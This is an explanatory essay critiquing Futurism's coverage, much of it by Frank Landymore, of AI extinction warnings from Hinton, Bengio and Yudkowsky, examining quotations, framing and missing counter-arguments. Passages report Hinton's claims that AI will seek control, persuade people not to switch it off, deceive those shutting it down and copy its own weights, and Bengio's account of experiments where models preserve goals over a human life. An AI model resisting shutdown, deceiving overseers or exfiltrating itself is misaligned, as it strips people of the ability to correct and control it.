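# Frank Landymore's Futurism reporting on AI pioneers' warnings of catastrophe

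## Landymore, Futurism and the warnings of 2023

Frank Landymore is a contributing writer at Futurism, a technology and science news site in New York. Since 2023 the site has reported repeatedly on warnings that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. The warnings have come from people including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Landymore wrote a report about Hinton in November 2025.

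Many readers will never read Yudkowsky's essays or hear Hinton lecture. They will form a view from the headline and half a dozen quotations in a news report, so it helps to know who writes these reports and how.

### A general reporter

On his Futurism author page, Landymore says he tries to make hard subjects clear, such as how governments regulate new technology and the "esoteric ideologies" of Silicon Valley executives. He says he also tries to keep some sense of awe when he writes about astrophysics and quantum computing. In the shorter biography under his articles, he lists astrophysics, the environment, and the business and ethics of AI and automation. He doesn't mention existential risk in either place, though "ideologies" would cover some of it.

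The story he puts first is about a very ordinary kind of AI. In January 2023 he reported that CNET, a large technology news site, had been publishing machine-written articles on personal finance since November, with titles such as "What is Zelle and How Does It Work?" The byline read "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that software had produced the text. Roush (2023), in *CNET is using AI to write stories*, credited the discovery to Landymore. Gizmodo split the credit between Futurism and an online marketer, Gael Breton, so Landymore's "I broke the story" slightly overstates his role. Futurism went on to find factual errors in several of the articles, and CNET paused the practice. Unlike most of the site's articles on extinction warnings, this was original reporting, in which a journalist finds something out and checks it.

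AI risk is also a small part of what Landymore writes. His author index ran to 33 pages by 2026. The last page lists ten of his earliest pieces, from the summer of 2022. Five are about space, and the rest cover new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, batteries made of sand and water, cannabis and hospital visits, driverless taxis, and a robot that behaved in racist and sexist ways when researchers ran it on a popular AI model. His later AI stories include one on OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, headlined "OpenAI Successfully Sheds Its Roots as an Ethical Non-Profit", and one on ChatGPT encouraging a bloody ritual for the demon Molech, which Futurism lists among its reports on chatbots and mental illness. These stories are about how companies behave and what their products do to people now. It would be unfair to judge a reporter with this beat as a specialist in the theory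 of AI catastrophe.

### How Futurism makes a second-hand report

Futurism began in 2014 and grew out of a Reddit page, according to Press Gazette's *Recurrent buys Futurism* (2021). Singularity University, a company named after the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, bought it in 2019. Recurrent Ventures, the owner of *Popular Science*, bought it two years later. Hebert (2021) praised the site's "uniquely progressive voice" in Recurrent's announcement of the sale, *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University*.

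Futurism's *About Us* page lists two staff writers and two contributors, of whom Landymore is one. The site publishes mostly news and earns its money from advertising, with some commission on sales. Its editors promise readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective", so a sardonic line in one of Landymore's articles may reflect the site's style as much as his own. Like those at any advertising-funded site, the editors have a reason to favour striking headlines, but that doesn't show that any particular headline is wrong.

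A second-hand report is a news article based on an interview, talk or essay that another outlet has published or covered. Landymore (2025), in *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, followed the usual steps. Hinton had spoken in public with Senator Bernie Sanders for an hour, and a *Business Insider* reporter had written about the event. Landymore took quotations from that article, marking them "as quoted by Business Insider" or "per BI". He added context about who Hinton is, what Hinton had said in earlier years, and some reasons to doubt him. The piece had its own headline and ended with a line beginning "More on AI", which linked to another Futurism story about Meta and teenagers.

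The method's weakness is that quotations are selected twice. A reporter at the first outlet chooses a few sentences from an hour of conversation, and the second writer chooses from those. Qualifications are easily lost in the process because they seldom make interesting reading.

Futurism's *Editorial Standards* page commits the site's writers and editors to verifying claims in the reporting they cite, and to qualifying those they can't verify but still think worth printing. They can easily verify whether Hinton said something, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in advance. By the site's own rule, then, an article that repeats such a forecast should include some qualification.

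### What the pioneers fear, and how sure they are

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI. The press has since called the three the "godfathers of AI". In 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

Hinton's main argument is about subgoals, the intermediate goals an AI system works out to reach the goal people give it. More control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek control, whatever its makers asked for. Hinton made this argument at a conference in May 2023, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He added that a system much cleverer than people would not need to act on the world directly, because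 it could talk people into acting for it. He was still making the argument three years later, when Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his view that no human villain is necessary for the worst outcome.

Hinton's best-known estimate dates from late December 2024, when he told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years. Macao News (2024) reported that he had "shortened the odds" from his earlier figure of 10 percent, but he was less definite in the interview. When the interviewer asked whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed, Hinton answered, in NDTV's account, "Not really, 10% to 20%." He replied "If anything" only when the interviewer pressed him on whether the odds had gone up.

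The figure has also referred to different events. In April 2025 Hinton told CBS there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", and Nolan (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton called this a "wild guess". He thought experts could agree only that the probability lay between 1 and 99 percent. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, so treating the two statements as one estimate adds something Hinton didn't say.

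In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's estimate of "10 to 20 percent" rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied the next month that he was not predicting anything, as reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over, he said, and he wanted people to see that the risk was about that serious. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off and now thinks it may be ten or less, according to the account of a BBC interview in 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Huang has a point, since no model or data set produces the estimate, but an honest guess from someone who knows the technology is still some evidence, as long as the reader can see that it is a guess.

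Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large AI research institute there. He too fears that AI could outsmart people and seize control, and he has spoken of feeling guilty about helping to invent it. In 2023 he said that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but that later ones might become "catastrophic" and there was "too much uncertainty" about the next few years, as Digital Trends quoted him. He bases his case more on that uncertainty than on any forecast, and he later argued that even a 1 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

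Yudkowsky is self-taught, has no university post and did not share the godfathers' prize. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and was writing about the dangers of AI some two decades before ChatGPT. He fears superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. While Hinton talks of a one in ten or one in five chance of catastrophe, Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everybody. That is why he would consider even airstrikes on data centres that defy an international ban. "Doomer", an often mocking label for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe, fits him much better than it fits Bengio.

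LeCun, the remaining godfather, thinks the fear is misplaced. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the BBC that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "just preposterously ridiculous". The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) attributes nearly the same words to an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He may have said it twice, or outlets may have confused the source as they copied one another. The next year he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the threat was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. He has since left Meta, and by May 2026 he was making a similar complaint about predictions of mass unemployment, which he called "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*).

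LeCun agrees with Hinton that machines will surpass human intelligence, though he puts this years or decades away. They disagree about what happens then. Hinton asks how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, and can think of only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. LeCun answers that an AI breaking free of its makers is "not the way anything works in the world". The two men have the same prize for the same body of work, so a reporter can't settle the dispute by citing credentials.

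Other critics question the evidence for the warnings. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ABC News in 2023 that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her criticism would stand even if LeCun were wrong about the engineering.

### Ten weeks in 2023

Most of these opinions became news in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked them to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause voluntarily.

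The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when the press took it up on 29 March, and it eventually gathered over 31,000. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio signed it. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories demanded a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anybody would verify it. Within two days the Future of Life Institute was correcting a misreading. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of products already on sale. No major laboratory paused. The signatories wrote of losing control of civilisation, and of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they did not use the word "extinction".

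Hinton had not signed. According to Fortune (2023), he told *The New York Times* at the beginning of May that he had left Google, his employer for over a decade, so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Fortune (2023) also carried his remark to *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Brown included some details that complicate the story of a whistleblower. Hinton, who was 75, gave his age as part of the reason for leaving. He didn't think Google had done anything wrong, and he considered it naive to expect development to stop, even if stopping might be rational.

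On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership did. The interests of Meta, LeCun's employer, don't readily explain his dissent, because the three companies whose heads signed have the same commercial stake in AI.

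The sentence is short because its drafters wanted people who disagreed about much else to be able to sign it. It contains no probability, date, or account of how extinction would happen. The signatories compared AI risk with nuclear war as a priority, but the center's own press office headed the release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which reads more like a claim about the size of the danger. Journalists who wanted odds or a mechanism had to get them from individual signatories, which led to more interviews and more second-hand reports.

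Writers can do very different things with this material. Two weeks after the statement, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, had LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" in the second half of the same headline, so that even someone who read no further knew there was a dispute. Three questions bring out such differences between one article and another:

1. What does the writer quote? Extinction, a takeover and mass unemployment are separate claims, and a hedge such as "wild guess" may or may not survive the cutting.
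2. How does the writer frame it? Framing covers the headline, the choice of words, the order of the material and the closing lines, all of which affect how seriously a reader takes the claim.
3. Who answers it? A counter-voice is a person or a finding that the writer cites against the claim. LeCun is the obvious candidate, and a critic with a name and an argument gives the reader more to go on than a remark that "many experts" disagree.

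## Futurism on Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio, spring 2023 to October 2025

No report by Landymore on Yudkowsky, Hinton or Bengio has turned up from before November 2025, when he wrote about Hinton's forecast of social breakdown. There may well be one, since he has published so much, but his colleagues seem to have covered the subject for most of this period. In the second half of 2025, Futurism's *artificial superintelligence* page listed eight stories, seven by Noor Al-Sibai and one by Maggie Harrison Dupré, a senior staff writer. The site's articles on the three men from these years are therefore evidence about Futurism and what its editors would accept, more than about Landymore.

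One of Al-Sibai's headlines on that page is "In Video, Godfather of AI Said He Was in Favor of AI Replacing Humankind". The accompanying summary says only that Hinton "seemed to endorse" the idea during a talk at MIT.

### The shutdown and the airstrikes

Yudkowsky (2023) published *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* in *Time* on 29 March 2023, the day the press took up the pause letter. He wrote that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He argued that existing methods will produce a superhuman AI that doesn't do what people want and doesn't care about them, and that to such a machine "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He expected that it would not stay inside computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure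 here would kill everyone. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making it safe could easily take half as long.

Futurism reported Yudkowsky's conclusion but left out nearly all of this reasoning. The article said he thinks the most likely result of building such a machine is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". It also included his concession that people could in principle survive it, given enough preparation and new science, which a writer who only wanted to make him look mad would have cut. But it doesn't explain why a machine would kill anybody, so readers can't judge whether he is right. It also calls him a "machine learning researcher", while the note under his essay describes him as a "decision theorist". Machine learning is the work of training systems like GPT-4, so the wrong label credits him with expertise that the note doesn't mention.

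"Shut it all down" fairly summarizes Yudkowsky's essay, which calls for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and a ceiling on computing power that governments would lower over the years. Futurism added "by any means necessary" in its own words. It then quoted his list of measures up to the line allowing no exceptions for governments and militaries, but left out the next sentence, which asks for "immediate multinational agreements" to keep the banned work from moving abroad. Its readers therefore had not been told of any agreement when they reached the airstrike passage, which refers to a "country outside the agreement".

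That cut changes the proposal a good deal. In the essay, governments make a treaty and would bomb a "rogue datacenter" to protect it, whereas in Futurism's version Yudkowsky wants to end AI "militantly", and anyone who disobeys will have "hell to pay". The treaty may still be a terrible idea, particularly since the country under attack might never have signed it, but it is a proposal about international law, and a reader could compare it with how states treat nuclear weapons programmes.

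Futurism left out Yudkowsky's statement that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. That is more alarming than the airstrikes, so Futurism wasn't simply picking the most shocking lines. Data Center Dynamics mentioned blowing up rogue data centres in its opening sentence, while Business Insider opened with "shut it all down".

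### What the "receipts" were

Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" share his expectation. Futurism said he "has the receipts", by which it meant a survey of experts, and reported that "a bunch of the respondents" were very worried about existential risk. The article gave no figures and didn't say who the experts were.

The essay links to a May 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, approached about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20 percent for too little technical safety research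 and 30 percent for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

The future could be worth drastically less without everybody dying. One respondent complained that the wording also covered a future "far better than the present" that could have been better still, and would have given a lower figure for outright disaster. The sample is also a problem, because people who choose a career in AI risk probably thought the risk was large before they started, although they have also spent longer on the question than most of their critics. Bensinger himself urged caution, partly because people's opinions may have affected whether they replied.

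Even this group was much less sure than Yudkowsky. He calls universal death "the obvious thing that would happen", while at least half of Bensinger's respondents put both of their answers at 30 percent or lower. The comparison isn't exact, because Yudkowsky's claim assumes that somebody builds a superhuman AI under something like present conditions and the survey questions didn't. Still, the survey is decent evidence that others shared his worry, but poor evidence for his level of confidence. Futurism could have made this clear by printing the two medians.

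A later survey by the group AI Impacts went far beyond the specialists, inviting about 20,000 researchers. Half of those who answered gave a probability of 5 percent or more to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions but declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed the doomer's perspective. Futurism couldn't have cited any of that in the spring of 2023, but it shows that the term "expert survey" can hide who answered and how the questions were framed.

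### Mockery and argument

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner about a girl called Nina, who lost a tooth the day GPT-4's test results came out, and writes of the grief of thinking that she won't get the chance to grow up. Futurism called this "'but what about the children' posturing" and said the posturing made it easy to see why Ellen Huet of Bloomberg had called him a "doomer".

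Readers may well find the passage manipulative, but Futurism also misreported it in ways that make it sound more like emotional blackmail. The article describes Nina as the couple's daughter, which the essay never says. It also reports Yudkowsky as telling people who share his fears that "their own kids are going to die too" unless they take a similarly hard line. In the essay, he uses those words to describe what policymakers would have to realise before they agreed to anything so drastic.

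The article then changes direction, ending with the suggestion that Yudkowsky's take "may be worth a listen" because he has dedicated his life to the subject and now thinks the danger is close. This is a weak reason, since decades of work show that someone is sincere and probably well informed, but people have devoted their lives to mistaken ideas before. The argument about failing on the first try, which the article left out, would have been a better reason to listen.

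Huet contributes only a label, and no critic explains what might be wrong with Yudkowsky's reasoning. It wouldn't have been hard to find one. The essay *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* had appeared on 21 March, eight days before the *Time* piece, on the forum where Bensinger had posted the survey.

Dupré, by contrast, openly disagreed with Hinton. In August 2025 Hinton told an industry conference in Las Vegas that people could not hope to keep smart AI agents submissive, because of the subgoals he had long warned about. He proposed instead giving them "maternal instincts", so that they would care for humans as a mother does for her baby. Dupré's article, *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, relied on a CNN report of the speech. She called Hinton "somewhat of an AI alarmist" and wrote that his theory "doesn't appear to be backed by science".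 The article is clearly not neutral reporting, which is a point in its favour because readers know whose opinion it is and can check the reasons.

Her reasons concern human mothers. She writes that many women don't bond with their babies at once, and that research finds attachment often develops over time, though pregnancy and parenthood do change the brain. She quotes Chelsea Conaboy, a journalist who wrote a book on the subject. In a 2022 essay, Conaboy called the notion of a ready-made female tenderness "relatively modern — and pernicious", and blamed men for promoting it.

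This article does include an opposing argument from a named source, Conaboy, but she was writing three years before the speech, and about women rather than machines. Her evidence weakens Hinton's use of the word "instinct" much more than it weakens his plan, which needs a more intelligent party to care reliably for a less intelligent one, whatever produces the caring. If mothers learn to care, that might even encourage someone who hopes to train software to do the same. Dupré fairly reports that Hinton had mentioned social pressure on mothers as well as instinct.

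A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to give an AI such a disposition, or how to check whether it has one. Dupré mentions this only in passing, when she doubts that anyone could do it "in a measurable way". Hinton would probably have agreed with much of this. Shein reports in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* that he acknowledged the idea was still theoretical and wanted more research on it. Dupré makes a stronger point when she rejects Hinton's choice between an AI that parents us and one that replaces us, since he gives no reason to think those are the only two possibilities.

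Dupré says less about the danger itself. She mentions Hinton's belief in a "significant chance" that AI will wipe out humankind, without giving his figure of 10 to 20 percent. She replies that superintelligence is "still theoretical" and that there are more immediate risks, such as social biases in training data. Her argument is about priorities and could be right even if Hinton is right about the subgoals, which she never disputes.

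### Bengio's "if" and his 1 percent

In October 2025 the site reported on an interview Bengio had given to *The Wall Street Journal*. Futurism's headline was *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*, under the label "Final Destination". Bengio himself said that if "we build machines that are way smarter than us" and they have "their own preservation goals", "that's dangerous".

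The picture caption drops the condition about goals and has Bengio saying that smarter machines "will ultimately lead to the end of humanity". The body of the article is more careful, describing a "dark path that could lead to the end of humankind". The headline's "barreling" is arguably fair as a description of speed, since Bengio does think companies are racing to build such machines, but it misleadingly implies that he considers extinction inevitable. He had just founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, which suggests he thinks extinction can be avoided.

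*Fortune* covered the same interview in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Its headline was better than Futurism's in keeping the "preservation goals" but worse in including "within 10 years". In the article, Bengio predicts that "major risks" could start to appear in five to ten years, which is a much looser claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported Bengio's call for independent third parties to examine how AI companies handle safety. Futurism left out both the dates and this call, which was the only action Bengio asked anyone to take.

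Futurism printed Bengio's most interesting argument nearly in full. He said some events are so bad that even a 1 percent chance of one is "not acceptable". The reasoning is based on expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. About 8 billion people are alive, so by this measure a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 80 million people, even without counting everyone who would otherwise have been born later. A precaution that cut the risk only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would still save 8 million lives in expectation.

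Bengio says that even a 1 percent risk of extinction would be intolerable, but he doesn't say how high he thinks the risk is. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude from the headline that he considers extinction nearly certain, or from the quotation that he puts the risk at 1 percent.

The argument's weak point is that it requires accepting 1 percent as a reasonable minimum. Suppose a sceptic such as LeCun put the chance at one in ten million. The expected loss would then be 800 lives, which is still terrible but no longer an obvious reason to hold back a technology that might save many more. Bengio's threshold can't settle a disagreement about the probability itself. Whether a risk is "not acceptable" also depends on what people would give up to avoid it, which the quotation doesn't address. Bengio was also talking about a wider class of events, including the destruction of democracies,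 to which the figure of 80 million doesn't apply.

The article wrongly says that Bengio and hundreds of other AI experts called in 2023 for "a moratorium on developing AI". The pause letter covered only the most powerful systems, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out at the time, and Futurism's own report on Yudkowsky had at least called it a six-month pause. The error makes Bengio look more radical than he was, and closer to Yudkowsky, who wanted the work stopped indefinitely.

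Bengio also cites "recent experiments", of the kind in which researchers set up a scenario that forces a model to choose between its goals and a person's life. Futurism's only hint that the situation is contrived is his phrase "in some circumstances". The article introduces the result as AI acting "in its own self-interest", but Bengio says that by preservation he means preserving "the goals that it was given". A system that holds on to goals people gave it is a problem, but it needn't have any interests of its own.

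Further down, the writer tries to calm things by warning that it is easy to fixate on scenarios out of *Terminator* when AI might end up as "one more tool that humans use to hurt other humans". The quotation that follows doesn't quite fit, because in it the AI influences people "through persuasion, through threats" and gets things done through them. The speaker's example of an AI helping a terrorist to build a virus could describe a human using an AI or an AI using a human, but his general point is close to Hinton's old one that a clever enough system could talk people into acting for it. So the writer's milder alternative may be part of how the catastrophe would happen.

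Nobody in the article disagrees with Bengio. The nearest thing to a second opinion is the link at the bottom to a Futurism story headlined "Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees". Poor performance at office work in 2025 doesn't show that the fear is overblown, though a reader might take the link as a hint that it is. To answer a claim about machines far smarter than people, somebody would also have to argue that such machines are a long way off, and the article doesn't include that argument.

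## Landymore on Hinton's forecast of social breakdown, November 2025

On the evening of 18 November 2025, Hinton answered questions for about an hour at Georgetown University in Washington, mostly from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. Landymore's report on the talk, "Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society", came out eight days later. Student journalists, national reporters and a conservative blog also covered the event, so readers can check much of what Landymore wrote.

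### The breakdown in the headline

Landymore never quotes Hinton predicting a "total breakdown". The nearest remark is in another account of the talk, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025). It reports that Sanders asked whether men such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison were concerned about mass unemployment. Hinton said they should be, but he didn't think they were. He said many of them hadn't absorbed that unpaid workers can't buy anything, and hadn't thought through "the massive social disruption we'll get if we get very high unemployment".

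That is a serious warning, but it is conditional, and disruption is less than total breakdown. Hinton also insisted that nobody can see far ahead. Fore (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, quotes him comparing the future of AI to driving in fog. The next year or two are clear, he said, but "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". In remarks transcribed in Hot Air's *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), he also compared forecasting to speeding down a freeway while looking in the rear-view mirror. Ten or 15 years ago, he said, he and others who believed in neural networks would have confidently put today's chatbots 30 to 50 years away.

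Someone could reasonably find this more alarming than a forecast, because the technology came earlier than expected. But it isn't a prediction that society will collapse, and Landymore included neither comparison.

Landymore also left out Hinton's only quoted words about social upheaval, which would have best supported the headline. He writes that the billionaires haven't "thought through" what happens to their sales when workers have no wages, and credits *Business Insider* for Hinton's words. In Combs's version, they hadn't thought through the social disruption. Either Landymore or *Business Insider* seems to have joined the start of one clause to the end of another, though the result is close to what Hinton meant.

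### Jobs and customers

Hinton argues that earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the people they displaced moved to work that machines couldn't do. An AI as intelligent as people could do the new work as well. Landymore explains this contrast briefly and then quotes Hinton: "The people who lose their jobs won't have other jobs to go to." The next sentence of the quotation begins "If AI gets as smart as people". Combs attaches the "if" clause to the first sentence instead, which makes the loss of jobs depend on AI matching human intelligence. Hinton was speaking, so either version could be right. His argument needs the condition in both cases, because a less capable AI would leave some jobs for people to move into.

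Another gap is that an AI might be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it now. According to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, Hinton addressed this at the university by asking where the companies would recover the roughly trillion dollars they are investing in data centres and chips. He said subscriptions would bring in some of it, but a main source would be "selling people AI that will do the work and work much cheaper". He concluded that "these guys" were betting on AI replacing people. Landymore quotes Hinton on the bet twice, once under the headline, but omits the trillion-dollar investment that explains it. He does mention Hinton's earlier opinion that the industry can't make a profit unless it replaces human labour.

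Fore reports that Hinton expects AI to create some new jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates. Landymore doesn't mention this, and the milder claim is easier to believe than one in which displaced workers have no new jobs to go to.

A company saves money by replacing its own staff, who spend most of their wages elsewhere, but if every company does this, they all lose customers. One obvious answer is for governments to tax the profits and pay everybody an income. Al-Sibai had already reported Hinton's reply to that proposal in *Godfather of AI Says His Creation Is About to Unleash Massive Unemployment*: a basic income "won't deal with human dignity". This objection is about people's sense of purpose and doesn't deny that they would have money to spend, so Hinton may think the customer problem can be solved. Landymore links to Al-Sibai's article but doesn't mention the proposal or the reply.

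### Knowledge and robot soldiers

Landymore finds it striking that Hinton thinks models like OpenAI's GPT-5 "know thousands of times more than us already", and objects that many experts would deny that a model "knows" what it is talking about. That dispute is real, but another remark Hinton made that evening makes his claim more modest. In Hot Air's transcript, he describes today's systems as answering any question "at the level of not very good expert". Both remarks are mainly about breadth. No human is even a mediocre expert on everything, and one can accept that models have this range without deciding whether to call it knowledge.

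The article ends with Hinton's warning about war. He argued that a country that sends robots to fight will have no dead soldiers to cause "political blowback" at home, so rich and powerful states would find it easier to start "invading little countries like Granada". He presumably meant Grenada, the Caribbean island that the United States invaded in 1983, but NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* also spells it "Granada".

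This prediction requires only machines that fight well enough, not an AI as clever as a person, so it could come true much sooner than the one about jobs. Hinton called casualties only one of the main barriers to invasion, and invaders also spend money and lose allies. Landymore explains this claim better than any other in his article, giving both the conclusion and the reason for it. The references to "imperial actions" and the "US military industrial complex" seem to be Landymore's own, because the words he quotes from Hinton apply to any rich and powerful country.

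### The takeover he left out

Landymore credits *Business Insider* for the quotations about jobs and customers but not for those about war. He links to the recording, so he may have listened to at least some of it. If he did, he left out Hinton's most frightening answer.

Sanders had brought up the film *2001*, in which a computer stops taking orders, and asked how likely that was. Hinton replied that he had gone public in 2023 to say "No, it's not science fiction. It's going to happen." It isn't clear whether he meant that AI would seize control or only that it would become smarter than people, which he discussed in his next sentence.

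Hinton then repeated his argument about subgoals, comparing an AI that seeks control with politicians who start out with good intentions. He said an AI agent will also try to stay in existence, because it can't do what people ask if it no longer exists. Nobody could turn it off, he argued, because it would persuade the person at the switch not to. He pointed out that someone who wanted to invade the Capitol could likewise talk other people into it without going there.

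He added that researchers have already seen AIs try to deceive people who want to turn them off, and try to copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to other systems. A sceptical reporter could have checked this claim, since it concerns things that have already happened. Even The Hoya, which reported directly on the talk, had trouble with the passage. It quotes Hinton as saying "We've actually started to see people who are trying to turn them off", which omits the AIs and their deception.

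The Hoya nevertheless gave the subject several paragraphs and quoted Anne Lindsay, a student who felt that the person who created AI "was talking about how it is going to take over the world". Landymore leaves out the takeover, the most dramatic part of the talk, though his headline is more dramatic than anything Hinton is known to have said about unemployment.

### An old remark about extinction

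Landymore mentions human extinction in one sentence, recalling that Hinton said it wouldn't be "inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humankind. He links to a 2023 Futurism report, which took the remark from CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023). Hinton was still working at Google when he gave that interview. Asked to put a number on the chance, he joked that it was between zero and 100 percent, then said, "It's not inconceivable, that's all I'll say."

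The phrase was therefore a way to avoid giving odds. Hinton had been giving odds for some time by November 2025, but Landymore's article omits his estimate of 10 to 20 percent and so makes him sound milder on this subject than he had become. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was still citing that estimate ten months later.

The article's timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, comes from the same interview. Hinton said he used to expect it in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less". Landymore gives the year of the quotation but presents it as what Hinton "believes" now. In the Al-Sibai article that Landymore linked to, Hinton gives a newer figure, saying many scientists expect superintelligence in "between five and 20 years". Superintelligence is more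 advanced than AGI, but Landymore defines AGI as having "human or superhuman" intelligence, so he could have used the newer figure.

Landymore also writes that Hinton drew attention in 2023 by saying he regretted his life's work, and "hasn't changed his tune since then". But Hinton no longer expressed that regret by October 2023, when he said on *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets because the technology's potential benefits were so large, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.

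### The prophet and the overlords

Landymore opens by writing that Hinton "never misses an opportunity to issue foreboding proclamations". He goes on to say that Hinton's forecasts leave little room for "human contrivances like optimism", and that a later remark "injected more fatalism". Landymore is gently mocking Hinton as habitually gloomy, which gives readers less reason to ask whether he is right this time.

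The line about optimism is a bit unfair to the talk. In The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had in mind?* (2025), Hinton wants universities to encourage students to use AI well, and Sanders says it could bring benefits such as better healthcare and cleaner energy. Most of the hope came from Sanders, though, and he doubted that the technology's owners would pursue any of these benefits. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, which hosted the talk, reports that Hinton closed by stressing that society can still shape what happens. When Sanders asked the students who was worried about AI's impact, nearly all of them raised their hands.

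Landymore is much harsher about the people who own the technology. After a paragraph of doubts about whether AI can replace workers, he tells readers to "never put it past your overlords" to find some other way of harming them, then moves on to the robot armies. Hinton accused the billionaires of carelessness when he said they hadn't understood the consequences of what they were doing, but Landymore's joke suggests that they mean to do harm.

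The mockery and the hostility work together, since a reader can smile at Hinton's gloom, doubt that the machines are any good, and still finish the article angry at the people selling them. This focus on the sellers is close to Sanders's position that the real question is who controls AI and who benefits from it, although Landymore doesn't quote him. It suits a reporter whose stated interests include the business and ethics of AI, but it leaves no room for Hinton's other fear, that nobody will be in control.

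### The paragraph of doubts

Landymore argues against Hinton in one of the article's 14 paragraphs. He writes that "many experts", whom he doesn't name, would dispute that AI knows things, and that attempts to replace workers with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) have "often failed embarrassingly", including in customer support. He concludes that easy replacement isn't "set in stone". He links to no source for the experts' view and only to Futurism's own stories for the failures.

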